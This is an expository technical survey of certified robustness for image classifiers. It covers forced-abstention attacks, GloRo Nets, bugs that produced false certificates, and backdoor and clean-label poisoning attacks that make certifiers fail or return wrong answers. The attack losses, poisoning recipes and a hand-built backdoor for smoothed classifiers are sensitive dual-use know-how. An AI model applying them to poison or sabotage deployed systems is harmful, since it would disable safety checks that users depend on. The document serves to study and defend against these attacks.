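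An incomplete certifier may fail at x′ even if x is truly robust at 2ε, because its bounds may be loose at x′. The rule still holds for such a certifier if the radius it certifies shrinks by no more than the distance the input moves. Randomized smoothing has this property when the vote shares are exact, and so do certifiers that use one fixed Lipschitz constant for the whole network. A certifier that chooses new linear bounds around each input may not have it.

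### Why a perfect certifier is still over-cautious

A better certifier can prevent failures caused by loose bounds, but even a check that uses a complete certifier fails on some inputs that the classifier gets right. Leino and colleagues call such checks over-cautious because they flag inputs that are "classified consistently with all valid inputs within a distance of ε".

To know that an attacker has not changed the answer, the system only needs to rule out that the input it received started as a valid input of another class. The certifier applies a stricter test, which fails if any point within ε has another class, even a point that no camera would produce.

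In the earlier example of the line with ε = 1, suppose that every real class A input lies at 1.5 or above and every real class B input at −1.5 or below. If the system receives 0.5, an attacker would have had to move a real class B input by at least 2 to produce it, which is twice the allowed distance, so A must be correct. The check still fails, even with a complete certifier, because the classifier assigns the numbers between −0.5 and 0 to class B. These numbers are within 1 of 0.5, although no real input lies there.

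If there were also a real B input at −0.4, abstaining at 0.5 would be right, since an attacker could have moved that input by 0.9 to reach 0.5. The classifier and the received number are the same in both cases; only the set of real inputs differs, and a robustness check has no information about that set. A designer could in principle replace the check with one that covers only real inputs, but this would require a reliable description of every input that can occur.

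More precise certifiers therefore solve only part of the problem. Mangal describes a run-time mechanism that balances speed and precision by combining over-approximate, under-approximate and exact certifiers. The exact certifier can certify an input that fails only because a faster one had loose bounds. It cannot certify the input at 0.5 in the example, because another class actually lies within ε. An attacker might also waste computing time by steering inputs towards the exact certifier, much as near-ties waste it in adaptive smoothing.

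Another approach is to accept less specific answers. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) adapts the robustness requirement to top-k accuracy, which counts a classifier as correct if the true class is among its k highest-scoring classes. Roughly, the set of leading classes must stay the same, but their order may change. If a photograph lies close to the boundary between two dog breeds but far from every other class, the system can certify that it shows one of the two. This lowers the rejection rate in domains where such answers are useful. The 2ε rule still applies at the boundaries between sets of classes, so an attacker can force abstentions there.

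### The same rule for smoothing

For a smoothed classifier, the 2ε rule follows from the worst-case vote share after a change of length d, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). Putting that share into the formula for the certified radius gives

R(x′) ≥ R(x) − d,

where R(x) is the certified radius at the clean image and R(x′) is the radius at the altered one. Ignoring sampling error, a system that demands a radius r therefore answers after any change of size d if the original radius was at least r + d. When r and d both equal ε, this is the 2ε rule. With a linear base classifier and a change straight towards the boundary, the radius shrinks by exactly d, so no better general guarantee is possible.

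The extra radius requires a much higher vote share. If σ = 0.5 and the system requires a radius of 0.5, a clean image needs a vote share of about 84% to get an answer. To guarantee an answer after a change of 0.5, the image needs a radius of 1.0 and a share of about 97.7%. At σ = 0.25, the required share rises from about 97.7% to about 99.997%. With 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, CERTIFY cannot establish a share that high for any image, because the sample size caps its radius at about 0.95.

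PREDICT corresponds to r = 0, and inside the certified radius it abstains only because of sampling. Requiring a radius of 0.5 reduces the protected distance by a further 0.5, and using more noisy copies cannot recover that loss.

### Networks with a built-in abstention output

Run-time certification is practical only if the check is fast. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) describes a check for ℓ2 changes that needs much less computation than sampling. Its networks, called GloRo Nets, have one extra output, ⊥, alongside the ordinary class scores, and they abstain when ⊥ scores highest.

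The network computes the ⊥ score from the other scores and their Lipschitz bounds. Let j be the class with the highest ordinary score, y_i the score of class i, and K_i the Lipschitz bound for that score. Then

y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε].

Within a distance ε, the leading score can fall by at most K_jε, and a rival's score can rise by at most K_iε. The formula adds both amounts to the rival's score. If the leader still scores higher than ⊥, no rival can overtake it within ε, and the answer has a certificate. The developer computes the Lipschitz bounds once, after training, so checking a live input adds almost no computation to classifying it.

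Suppose a network gives a score of 5 to "30 km/h limit" and 2 to "50 km/h limit", both Lipschitz bounds are 1, and ε = 1. The ⊥ score is 2 + 2 = 4, so the network answers "30 km/h limit". Its lead is 3, and the check requires a lead of more than 2. An attacker who moves the image by d can reduce the lead by at most 2d, so the image is guaranteed to pass the check if d is below 0.5. For this to hold for every change of up to 1, the clean image would need a lead of more than 4, which is twice what the check requires.

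Since Lipschitz bounds are usually loose, an attacker will often need a larger change than this calculation suggests.

An attacker with a copy of the network can easily target the ⊥ output. Existing attacks search for a small change to the input that gives a chosen wrong class the highest score, and the attacker can choose ⊥ instead of a wrong class. Each step needs one gradient computation, compared with 1,000 in the attack on Cohen and colleagues' smoothing method.

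Forcing a classifier to abstain (output ⊥) does not violate global robustness, the guarantee behind GloRo Nets. Global robustness requires that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes, with ⊥ treated as agreeing with every class. An attacker cannot turn "30 km/h limit" into "50 km/h limit", but may turn either into ⊥. The GloRo paper points out that a network could satisfy the definition by returning ⊥ for every input. GloRo Nets rely on training to keep real inputs out of the ⊥ region.

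Leino and colleagues also prove that a check at ε/2 is enough for global robustness at ε. If the network answers on two inputs within ε of each other, its answer doesn't change within ε/2 of either input. The midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so the two answers must agree. On the line with ε = 1, this smaller check lets the attacker force abstentions on inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 from the boundary, instead of between 1 and 2. The system also abstains less often when nobody is attacking it.

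The smaller check's guarantee is weaker because it covers only clean inputs on which the system would have answered. For example, a check at 0.5 makes the system abstain on a class A input at 0.3. An attacker can move that input by 1 to −0.7, where the check passes and the system wrongly answers B. A check at 1 would have failed there. A smaller check therefore reduces abstentions but gives up some protection against wrong answers, and the band of inputs that an attacker can push into abstention is still as wide as the distance the attacker can move an input.

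### Training for 2ε

The 2ε rule suggests a remedy, which is to train the network to be robust at 2ε but keep the run-time check at ε. The two radii must differ because if the designer also raised the check to 2ε, the vulnerable inputs would be those between 2ε and 3ε from the boundary, and the system would abstain on more clean inputs.

GloRo Nets are straightforward to train for 2ε because their training already penalises abstention. ⊥ is never the correct class for a training image, so the ordinary training loss is high unless the network both classifies the image correctly and certifies it at ε. The developer would use 2ε in the formula for the ⊥ score during training, then change it back to ε for deployment and keep the same weights.

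Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss that treats accuracy and robustness separately:

L = L_CE(f(x), y) + λD_KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x)).

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which penalises the ordinary network f for giving a low probability to the correct class y. The second term measures how much the output distribution changes when ⊥ is added, where f̄ is the network that includes ⊥. A larger λ puts more weight on certification. In a network trained for 2ε, λ would also affect how much accuracy the developer gives up for protection against forced abstention.

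The distance between classes limits what training can achieve. The GloRo paper proves that two inputs with different classes can both be robust at a distance s only if they lie more than 2s apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would have to belong to both classes. For both to be robust at 2ε, they must therefore lie more than 4ε apart. If two real inputs of different classes lie 3ε apart, a network may answer correctly on both when they are clean, but an attacker can force an abstention on at least one of them, however the network was trained.

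Suitable classifiers exist where the classes are far enough apart. Leino and colleagues show that if a network's local Lipschitz bounds certify a finite set of points, there is another classifier that gives the same answers on those points and certifies them all with a single global bound. Its score rises steadily with distance from the boundary. They caution that training may not find this classifier, and that even if it does, the computed bound may be too loose.

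Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) use results of this kind in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* to argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict in theory, provided differently labelled inputs are well separated. Protecting against forced abstention doubles the separation this argument requires. For a given ε, the argument may therefore hold when the aim is only to prevent wrong answers, but fail when the aim is also to guarantee an answer.

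In practice, high certified accuracy is hard to achieve at large radii. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, a GloRo Net reached 63% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58, several percentage points higher than any earlier method. An ordinary MNIST network can classify over 98% of the test digits correctly. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows how much accuracy can be lost when a large radius is required, even on an easy task. By the 2ε rule, the GloRo Net with a run-time check at 0.79 would still answer correctly on at least 63% of the test digits after any change of up to 0.79. Mangal writes that certified accuracies comparable to the best ordinary accuracies remain elusive, even with training designed for robustness.

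Training for 2ε also assumes that the attacker keeps the change small. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to go unnoticed has a reason to do so, but one who only wants the system to abstain may not care whether the change is noticeable, and could cover a road sign with tape. The training protects against changes that leave the input looking normal, which matter most when the attacker wants the abstentions to pass for ordinary failures.

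### What a verified certifier changes

A certificate also depends on the program that issues it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published GloRo code that could produce false certificates:

- **Small weights.** The code could compute Lipschitz constants that were far too low. The researchers took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, and left its true robustness essentially unchanged. The code then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.
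- **Equal scores.** The code certified any input for which all the class scores were equal, at any radius. An attacker with a copy of the network could find such an input by gradient search.
- **Rounding.** Computers store most numbers with limited precision. For networks with very tiny weights, rounding could reduce the computed Lipschitz constant to zero.

Rounding affects other certifiers too. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. When a perturbation counted as inside the radius if standard software measured it as inside, the attack succeeded over 50% of the time on random linear classifiers and 15% of the time on an MNIST network. These are attacks on integrity, because the system gives a wrong answer with a false certificate.

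Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The certifier first computes an upper bound L_ij on how fast the difference between the scores of classes i and j can change with the input. It then certifies an answer j at radius ε only if j leads every other class i by more than εL_ij. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and it replaces the original method of estimating Lipschitz constants, which does not guarantee an upper bound.

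The proof establishes that the program is sound, but doesn't guarantee how often it will succeed. A program that never certified anything would also be sound. A degradation attack makes a correct certifier fail, so verifying the code does not prevent it. The input at 0.5 on the line would still cause an abstention.

Fixing the flaws makes the system safer against wrong answers, but it can also cause more abstentions. An input with equal scores lies on a decision boundary, where a correct check has to fail. An attacker who finds such an input now gets an abstention instead of a false certificate. If the old code underestimated a Lipschitz constant, correcting it raises the lead an answer needs, so some inputs that used to pass will fail.

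The verified program could still help a developer measure the risk of forced abstention. Suppose it certifies a clean input at 2ε, so the leading class is ahead of each rival by more than 2εL_ij. A change of size ε can reduce that lead by at most εL_ij, which leaves more than the εL_ij needed to pass the run-time check. A developer could therefore run the program at 2ε on clean inputs to find those where no change of up to ε can force an abstention. This argument is simple arithmetic, but it is not part of the soundness property proved in Dafny. Tobler and colleagues also acknowledge that some rounding issues remain, so an input whose lead is barely large enough might still fail.

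## How can a hidden trigger make a model impossible to certify?

Training a network to be robust at 2ε protects it from forced abstention only if the attacker changes the input by at most ε. An attacker who can interfere with training is not bound by that limit. Lorenz and colleagues designed two attacks that plant a backdoor in the model before deployment. The model still classifies and certifies ordinary inputs about as well as a clean model. But when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, certification usually fails and the system abstains.

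Earlier backdoor attacks were meant to make models give wrong answers. For example, an attacker might train a face recognition model to misidentify anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses. Lorenz and colleagues describe their backdoors as the first to target a certifier.

The trigger is a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the upper left corner of the image. On MNIST, where the corners are black, it changes 16 of the 784 pixels by their full range, from 0 to 1. The experiments measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ distance). The certifier covers changes of up to ε = 0.01 to 0.05 per pixel, so the trigger's change is 20 to 100 times the largest that a clean image's certificate covers. The attack therefore makes the certifier fail on the triggered image without contradicting any certificate.

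The white square doesn't make digits harder to certify unless the model has a backdoor. At ε = 0.02, with ordinary training and no attack, the certifier succeeded on 87.5% of clean digits and 88.3% of digits with the square.

### What the attacker controls

Lorenz and colleagues consider two levels of access. An attacker with direct access trains the model and chooses what the training optimises. This can happen when a company buys a finished model from a supplier because training is expensive or because the supplier keeps its data and methods secret. An attacker with indirect access can only add examples to the data the victim trains on, which is possible when that data comes from users or the web. In both cases the attacker must also be able to put the trigger on inputs after deployment, for instance with a sticker on a road sign.

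The victim will test the model before using it. A backdoor that causes wrong answers can pass such a test if the model is accurate on clean data. But a victim who plans to rely on a certifier will also measure how often the certifier succeeds on a test set, and a low rate would reveal the attack. The attacker therefore wants a model that is accurate and easy to certify on clean inputs, but hard to certify on triggered ones.

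The attacker does not need the model to answer correctly on triggered inputs, because the victim doesn't know the trigger and cannot test for it. If the victim did obtain some triggered inputs, the failed certificates would reveal that something was wrong even if the model's answers were correct.

The backdoor also undermines offline certification, because triggered inputs do not resemble the developer's test set. A system without a run-time check would keep returning predictions, with no sign that it was no longer robust.

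### The direct attack

An attacker who controls training can turn these aims into a single loss, which training then minimises:

L = αL_nat + βL_rob + γL_bckd.

L_nat is the usual cross-entropy loss on clean images, which rewards accuracy. L_rob rewards robustness on clean images and comes from a training method called CROWN-IBP. This method computes bounds on the class scores over all permitted changes to an image, then trains the network to keep the correct class's lower bound well above the other classes' upper bounds. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term.

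L_bckd is new, and it applies to triggered images. If y is the correct class, l_y is the lower bound on its score and u_i is the upper bound on the score of class i, then

L_bckd = max(0, min over i ≠ y of [l_y − u_i]).

The difference l_y − u_i is the correct class's guaranteed lead over class i. The formula takes the smallest of these leads, which must be positive for the correct answer to be certified. If the correct class has a lower bound of 3 and its two rivals have upper bounds of 1 and 2.2, the guaranteed leads are 2 and 0.8, so the loss is 0.8. Training reduces the loss to 0, at which point the correct class's lower bound equals a rival's upper bound and the certificate fails.

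Without the floor at zero, training could keep lowering the loss by increasing the overlap between the bounds, and it would diverge. The floor also makes the weights easy to choose. Because L_bckd soon reaches zero, the attacker can give it a large weight without harming accuracy or robustness on clean images. Lorenz and colleagues computed L_bckd at a radius of ε/2 instead of ε and found that this helped the backdoor generalise.

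However, the loss uses the correct class, whereas a run-time certifier tests whichever class the network predicts. If the network confidently labels a triggered 3 as a 7, the loss is zero, but the certifier may still certify the 7. The system then gives a wrong answer with a valid certificate instead of abstaining.

Lorenz and colleagues also tested a version with a fourth term, the cross-entropy loss on triggered images. They added it to make the backdoor harder to notice, since the model then classifies triggered images correctly too. Correct classification also ensures that the certifier has failed whenever the backdoor loss is zero.

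### The indirect attack

An attacker who cannot choose the loss can still poison the training data. Lorenz and colleagues added the trigger to ordinary images, gave each one a random label from all the classes, and put them in the training set. The poisoned images amounted to 1% of the clean data, or about 600 for MNIST's 60,000 images. The victim's own training already provides accuracy and robustness on clean images, so the poison only has to affect triggered ones.

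Random labels work because they make confidence costly. With ten equally likely labels, the average cross-entropy loss on a triggered image is

−(1/10)(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₁₀),

where p₁ to p₁₀ are the probabilities that the network gives to the ten classes. This is smallest when all ten are equal, and the loss is then about 2.30. A network that gave 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others would have an average loss of about 4.15. Training therefore pushes the network towards equal probabilities on triggered images, which means equal scores. If the scores start out almost level, even a slight change, or slightly loose bounds, will remove the lead that a certificate requires.

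An ordinary backdoor may instead produce wrong predictions that are easy to certify. The attacker gives all the triggered training images the same wrong label, so the network can learn to predict that label with high confidence and a wide margin.

In practice the scores don't become completely equal. After poisoning, ordinarily trained networks still classified 29.3% of triggered digits correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so some information about the digit evidently survives.

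### Results on handwritten digits

Lorenz and colleagues trained small networks with four fully connected layers on MNIST. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training (which mixes in images altered by an attack) and CROWN-IBP. They then ran auto_LiRPA, a certifier that keeps linear bounds on each layer's outputs, on the whole test set.

The table shows the percentage of triggered digits on which the certifier succeeded, whether or not the answer was right. A system with run-time certification would answer this percentage of them. The accuracy figures are means across models, since each value of ε had its own model.

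| Attack | Training | Accuracy on triggered digits | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 98.2 | 96.9 | 88.3 | 58.3 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| None | Adversarial | 98.7 | 97.7 | 92.3 | 70.6 | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| None | CROWN-IBP | 98.8 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Direct | Three-term loss | 46.9 | 61.5 | 14.6 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 20.5 |
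| Direct | With accuracy term | 98.6 | 95.7 | – | 7.8 | – | 0.0 |
| Indirect | Ordinary | 29.3 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Indirect | Adversarial | 30.9 | 49.9 | 15.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Indirect | CROWN-IBP | 8.8 | 49.2 | 33.8 | 45.9 | 84.7 | 93.6 |

The CROWN-IBP rows are the most relevant to a real deployment, because a developer who wants to certify live inputs would probably train the model for certification. At ε = 0.02, a model trained this way answers on 97.2% of triggered digits if nobody has attacked it, 33.8% after data poisoning, and 14.6% after the direct attack.

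The zeros for ordinary and adversarial training reflect only a small drop. At ε = 0.05, the certifier succeeded on only 4% to 10% of triggered digits before any attack, so a run-time system would already have been close to useless.

The clearest availability attack is the direct attack with the extra accuracy term. At ε = 0.05 the certifier failed on every triggered digit, although the network still classified 98.6% of them correctly, so almost every abstention discarded a correct answer. At ε = 0.01 the certifier still succeeded on 95.7% of triggered digits. Lorenz and colleagues expected this, because a network that has to classify the unaltered image correctly must be fairly confident about it, and a very small ε leaves little room for the bounds to overlap.

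These backdoors were hard to notice on clean data. The direct attack lowered the certifier's success rate on clean digits by less than half a percentage point at every ε. Poisoning had almost no effect on clean digits with CROWN-IBP training and lowered the rate by less than 6 points with the other two kinds of training.

The published paper by Lorenz and colleagues reports that poisoning 1% of the data can make a model unavailable for up to 100% of inputs once the trigger is added. An earlier draft, the source of the detailed figures here, attributed a maximum fall in certification of 95 points to poisoning 1% of the data. In the draft's tables, however, the 95-point fall comes from the direct attack, and the largest fall from data poisoning is 77 points. Poisoning reaches 100% abstention in those tables only where the certifier had succeeded on at most 34% of triggered digits before poisoning.

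The draft also gives inconsistent figures for the certifier's success rate on triggered digits after ordinary training with 1% poison at ε = 0.02. The main results and a later pruning experiment both give 15.6%, while a separate experiment on the amount of poison gives 3.5%. The higher figure has better support, because a second certifier gave 15.9% on the same model. The lower one may come from a different training run. Runs may vary a good deal, because the experiment on the amount of poison gave 8.9% with 0.5% poison, which is lower than the main result with twice as much. With either figure, the system would abstain on at least 84% of triggered digits.

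### When the backdoor causes wrong answers instead

With CROWN-IBP training, data poisoning no longer causes many abstentions at large radii. At ε = 0.05, the certifier succeeded on 93.6% of triggered digits, only slightly less than without an attack.

The system would still be compromised. The poisoned CROWN-IBP models averaged only 8.8% accuracy on triggered digits, about the same as guessing, so most of the certified answers at the two largest radii must have been wrong. An attacker trying to cause abstentions would instead have caused wrong answers with valid certificates.

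Lorenz and colleagues suggest that CROWN-IBP's emphasis on worst-case bounds is responsible. Its loss rewards a wide margin across the whole permitted region. When the labels carry no information, the network can achieve that margin by predicting an arbitrary class very robustly. They did not test this conjecture separately.

Wrong certified answers also appear in other rows of the table. With ordinary training at ε = 0.01, the certifier succeeded on 53.6% of triggered digits, but the poisoned models classified only 29.3% of all triggered digits correctly on average, so at least 24% received a wrong answer with a valid certificate. The three-term direct attack has a similar problem. At ε = 0.05, the certifier succeeded on 20.5% of triggered digits. Adding the accuracy term reduced this to zero, as one would expect if the remaining certificates were mostly for wrong answers.

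The answer rate alone therefore understates the damage to the victim. The run-time check does not rule out these wrong answers, because the white square is much larger than ε.

### Traffic signs and larger networks

Lorenz and colleagues repeated the poisoning attack on GTSRB, a German set of traffic sign photographs with 43 classes. They used a network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. The radii are smaller than those for MNIST because the task is harder. The table gives the percentage of images on which the certifier succeeded.

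| Training | ε | Clean, no attack | Clean, poisoned | Triggered, no attack | Triggered, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.005 | 46.7 | 38.4 | 47.3 | 13.1 |
| Ordinary | 0.010 | 18.7 | 11.0 | 19.3 | 3.0 |
| Adversarial | 0.005 | 62.5 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 17.5 |
| Adversarial | 0.010 | 40.1 | 32.0 | 40.5 | 9.3 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.005 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 40.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.010 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 32.2 |

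The attack worked with all three kinds of training, and CROWN-IBP again gave the most resistance. Without CROWN-IBP, the poison was easier to notice than on MNIST. With ordinary training at ε = 0.010, the certifier's success rate on clean signs fell from 18.7% to 11.0%. A developer could only notice this drop by comparing the model with one trained on clean data, and a victim of poisoning may not have such a model. With CROWN-IBP, the figures for clean signs hardly changed.

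The effect was smaller on a larger network with six convolutional layers and adversarial training. At ε = 0.003, the certifier succeeded on 50% of clean signs and 32% of triggered ones. At ε = 0.005, those rates fell to 20% and 10%. At ε = 0.010, it succeeded on none, with or without the attack.

Lorenz and colleagues argue that the attack has no inherent size limit, because poisoning the data does not depend on the model. This is true of the method, but these results are weak evidence that its effect stays large. The results also show that the certifier itself is the first obstacle, since a run-time system that abstains on half of its clean inputs at a tiny radius is hard to use even without an attack.

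### Does the attack depend on the certifier?

Lorenz and colleagues tested whether their attack merely exploited a quirk of one certifier, which would be easy to fix, by running a second certifier, DeepPoly, on their poisoned MNIST models at ε = 0.02. DeepPoly certified 15.9% of triggered digits with ordinary training, 15.8% with adversarial training and 33.8% with CROWN-IBP, almost the same rates as auto_LiRPA. On clean digits, the two certifiers' results were identical to the first decimal place.

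Both certifiers use one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for each layer, so their close match is less informative than a test with a very different method would be. The DeepPoly test also covered only data poisoning, not the direct attack. The direct attack trains the network against a certifier's bounds, so it might work partly by loosening those bounds, in which case a different certifier might succeed where the first failed.

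A complete certifier would help settle this, because it fails only where a real adversarial example exists. If it certified triggered inputs, the system could use it as a slower second check and recover many of the lost answers. For data poisoning, real adversarial examples seem likely, since random labels shrink the actual margins between class scores and the attacker never uses a certifier's bounds. The networks are small, which may make such a test feasible, but Lorenz and colleagues do not report one.

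### Why existing backdoor defences failed

Lorenz and colleagues tried three defences designed for backdoors that cause wrong answers.

**Fine-pruning** removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, on the assumption that a backdoor relies on them. It then retrains the network briefly on a small set of trusted images. The original method prunes the last convolutional layer, but these MNIST networks have none, so Lorenz and colleagues pruned the 128-neuron layer just before the output. They used a poisoned model with ordinary training, at ε = 0.02.

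| Neurons removed | Clean: accuracy | Clean: certified | Triggered: accuracy | Triggered: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4 | 86.6 | 29.3 | 15.6 |
| 25% | 98.5 | 87.5 | 25.2 | 36.3 |
| 50% | 98.3 | 89.0 | 36.4 | 31.8 |
| 75% | 97.8 | 90.8 | 63.6 | 38.0 |

Pruning helped somewhat but did not remove the backdoor. With 75% of the neurons pruned, the system would still abstain on 62% of triggered digits, compared with 9% of clean ones. With 25% pruned, it would abstain less often than before pruning, but accuracy on triggered digits also fell, and at least 11% of them would get a wrong answer with a valid certificate. The backdoor evidently does not depend only on neurons that have low activations on clean data. Heavier pruning might have helped more, since clean accuracy had dropped by only 0.6 points at 75%.

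**Neural Cleanse** searches for the trigger by finding, for each class, the smallest change that makes the network assign every image in a clean set to that class. With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker's chosen class needs an unusually small change, so it stands out. The random-label backdoor leads to no particular class, so Neural Cleanse found no outlier and could not begin its removal step, which needs the recovered trigger.

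**Trojan network detection** looks for the unusually strong neuron activations that ordinary backdoors tend to create. It constructs an input that produces strong activations, then compares the class scores for that input with those for a clean input. A large difference marks the model as suspicious. In the attacked network, the scores for every class changed by a similar amount, and the method did not flag the network.

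Neural Cleanse and trojan network detection both failed because they look for signs of a target class. A defender could instead search for a small patch that makes certification fail on many clean images. The backdoor loss L_bckd would be a natural objective for that search because it measures how close each image is to losing its certificate. Lorenz and colleagues call for defences designed for this kind of attack but do not try this search.

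A defender could also look for the attack in the training data, which none of the three defences examines. About 90% of the randomly labelled images have a wrong label when there are ten classes, and about 98% when there are 43. A developer who checked labels, by hand or with a separately trained model, might find a group of mislabelled images that all had a white square in the same corner. A less conspicuous trigger would make the pattern harder to find. Checking labels would not help against the direct attack, because the victim never sees the training data.

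Some defences use randomized smoothing to certify protection against backdoors. Earlier ones used one fixed noise level, while *Cert-SSB* (2025) chooses the noise separately for each input. But if such a defence abstains whenever its own proof fails, an attacker can target that check too.

### Could the same backdoor work on smoothing?

Lorenz and colleagues tested only certifiers that compute bounds on the class scores. They think similar backdoors could probably be planted in smoothed classifiers, but their draft doesn't test this. Nobody appears to have published such a test since, or to have independently replicated the original attack.

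The direct attack should carry over, because an attacker who supplies the base classifier can make it split its votes. Suppose the noise level is σ = 0.5 and the trigger is the same white square on a black corner. The average of the 16 corner pixels is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.125, so a threshold at 0.5 detects the trigger correctly in more than 99.99% of noisy copies. The attacker can then build a base classifier that works normally without the trigger. With the trigger, it returns class A if the noisy top-left pixel is above 1 and class B if it is below.

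Each case occurs in about half of the noisy copies, so the vote is nearly tied, and both PREDICT and CERTIFY would almost always abstain. Clean images would keep nearly all their votes, so a test on clean data would look normal. This construction is hand-made, but it shows that smoothing does not by itself protect against an attacker who controls the base classifier.

The effect of data poisoning is harder to predict. Random labels make the class scores nearly equal, which defeats a certifier that needs a clear lead in the scores. Smoothing, however, counts only which class scores highest on each noisy copy. If a poisoned network gives the same class a score of 0.12 and the others slightly less on almost every copy, that class gets almost every vote and a large certified radius. The attack would cause abstentions only if the noise often changed which class scored highest. Otherwise the smoothed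 classifier would return an arbitrary class with a valid certificate, much as the CROWN-IBP networks did at large radii.

An experiment could settle this by adding images with the trigger and random labels to a smoothed classifier's training data, then measuring how often PREDICT and CERTIFY abstain on triggered test images and how often they return a wrong class. The nearest published work is *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* by Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020). They weakened the certificates of smoothed classifiers by poisoning the training data, but did not use a trigger.

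## How can poisoned training data shrink the certificates of a whole class?

Poisoned training data can also make certification fail on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Mehra and colleagues designed an attack that slightly alters the training images of one class, such as ships. A model trained on these images has smaller certified radii on clean photographs of ships, so a system that requires a minimum radius abstains on more of them. The remaining certificates are true, because the poison makes the model itself less robust and the certifier correctly reports the smaller radii.

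The attacker changes each pixel value by at most ε, which is 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10 (about 8 of 256 brightness levels). Researchers call this a clean-label attack because every altered image still looks like its class and keeps its correct label. Checking labels might expose the randomly labelled images of the backdoor attack, but it would not reveal this attack.

### Optimising against the victim's training

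The attacker has to predict how the victim's training will respond to the altered images. Mehra and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise R(θ*(u)) over u, where θ*(u) is the θ that minimises L(D_clean ∪ u; θ).

Here u is the set of altered images, D_clean is the rest of the training set, and L is the loss of the victim's robust training method. The inner problem is the victim's training, which produces the network weights θ*. R is the average certified radius (ACR) of the target class on clean images, with wrong answers and abstentions counting as zero. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses u to minimize R while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value.

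Solving this requires gradients, which vote counts don't provide because they change in jumps. The attack therefore uses a soft smoothed classifier, which averages class probabilities over the noisy copies, as in the confidence certificate of Kumar and colleagues. If the probability of "ship" on one copy rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the vote stays the same but the average rises slightly. The attack puts these averages into the usual radius formula in place of the vote shares. It also pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which keeps the resulting radius close to the real one.

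The gradient for the altered images is then

dR/du = −(∂²L/∂u∂θ)(∂²L/∂θ²)⁻¹(∂R/∂θ).

The last factor is the effect of the weights on the ACR, and the other two give the effect of the images on the trained weights. The middle factor is the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network. This inverse is too large to compute, so the attack approximates its product with the last factor. Each round trains the network briefly, estimates the gradient, moves the images in the direction that lowers R, and clips them to the permitted range. The network restarts from random weights every few rounds so that the poison does not depend on one training run. The method still needed too much computation for ImageNet, which Mehra and colleagues left to future work.

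### Why the radii shrink

In a one-dimensional example, class A inputs centre on −1, class B inputs centre on 1, and the classes are the same size. A linear classifier trained with squared loss puts its boundary halfway between the two averages, at 0. The attacker then moves every class A training input 0.4 further from the boundary, so that their average is −1.4. This moves the boundary to −0.2. For a linear classifier, an input's certified radius is its distance from the boundary, so the radius for a clean class A input at −1 falls from 1 to 0.8, a drop of half the attacker's shift.

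Moving half of the class by 0.8 would have the same effect, because the boundary depends only on the averages. In this model, an attacker who can alter fewer images needs proportionally larger changes.

The example also suggests that the developer's choice of test data matters. Mehra and colleagues measured radii on clean test images. If the developer instead takes test inputs from the poisoned collection, a typical class A input lies at −1.4, which is 1.2 from the new boundary, so the certificates would appear to have grown. Neural networks may behave differently, but a test set from an independent source is safer.

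For networks, the evidence that poisoning moves the boundary is experimental. Mehra and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers and measured how much, on average, clean images of ships had to be changed to alter the prediction. With σ = 0.25, poisoning reduced this average from 1.75 to 0.13. This confirms that the smaller certificates reflect a real loss of robustness, not just looser bounds.

### Ordinary poisoning fails against robust training

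Earlier poisoning attacks were designed for victims who use ordinary training. Mehra and colleagues tested such an attack, with the same limits on pixel changes, against ordinary training and three robust training methods for smoothed classifiers. Gaussian augmentation trains the base classifier on noisy images. SmoothAdv trains it on adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier. MACER adds a term to the loss that rewards a larger certified radius. The table gives the base classifier's accuracy on the target class, in per cent, with σ = 0.25 for the robust methods.

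| Training | Digit 8, clean data | Digit 8, poisoned | Ships, clean data | Ships, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 60.1 | 92.7 | 0.4 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 99.0 | 98.3 | 88.8 | 88.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 99.2 | 99.3 | 79.5 | 75.0 |
| MACER | 99.2 | 98.3 | 87.1 | 88.5 |

The poison that almost eliminated correct answers on ships under ordinary training had little effect under robust training. This protection disappears when the attacker optimises the poison against the robust training method.

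### Results of the certificate attack

The next table shows results for the attack on certificates when each victim uses the training method the attacker planned for. The last two columns give the percentage of test images in the target class that the smoothed classifier certified correctly with a radius above zero. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Target | Training | σ | ACR, clean data | ACR, poisoned | Certified, clean data | Certified, poisoned |
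|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
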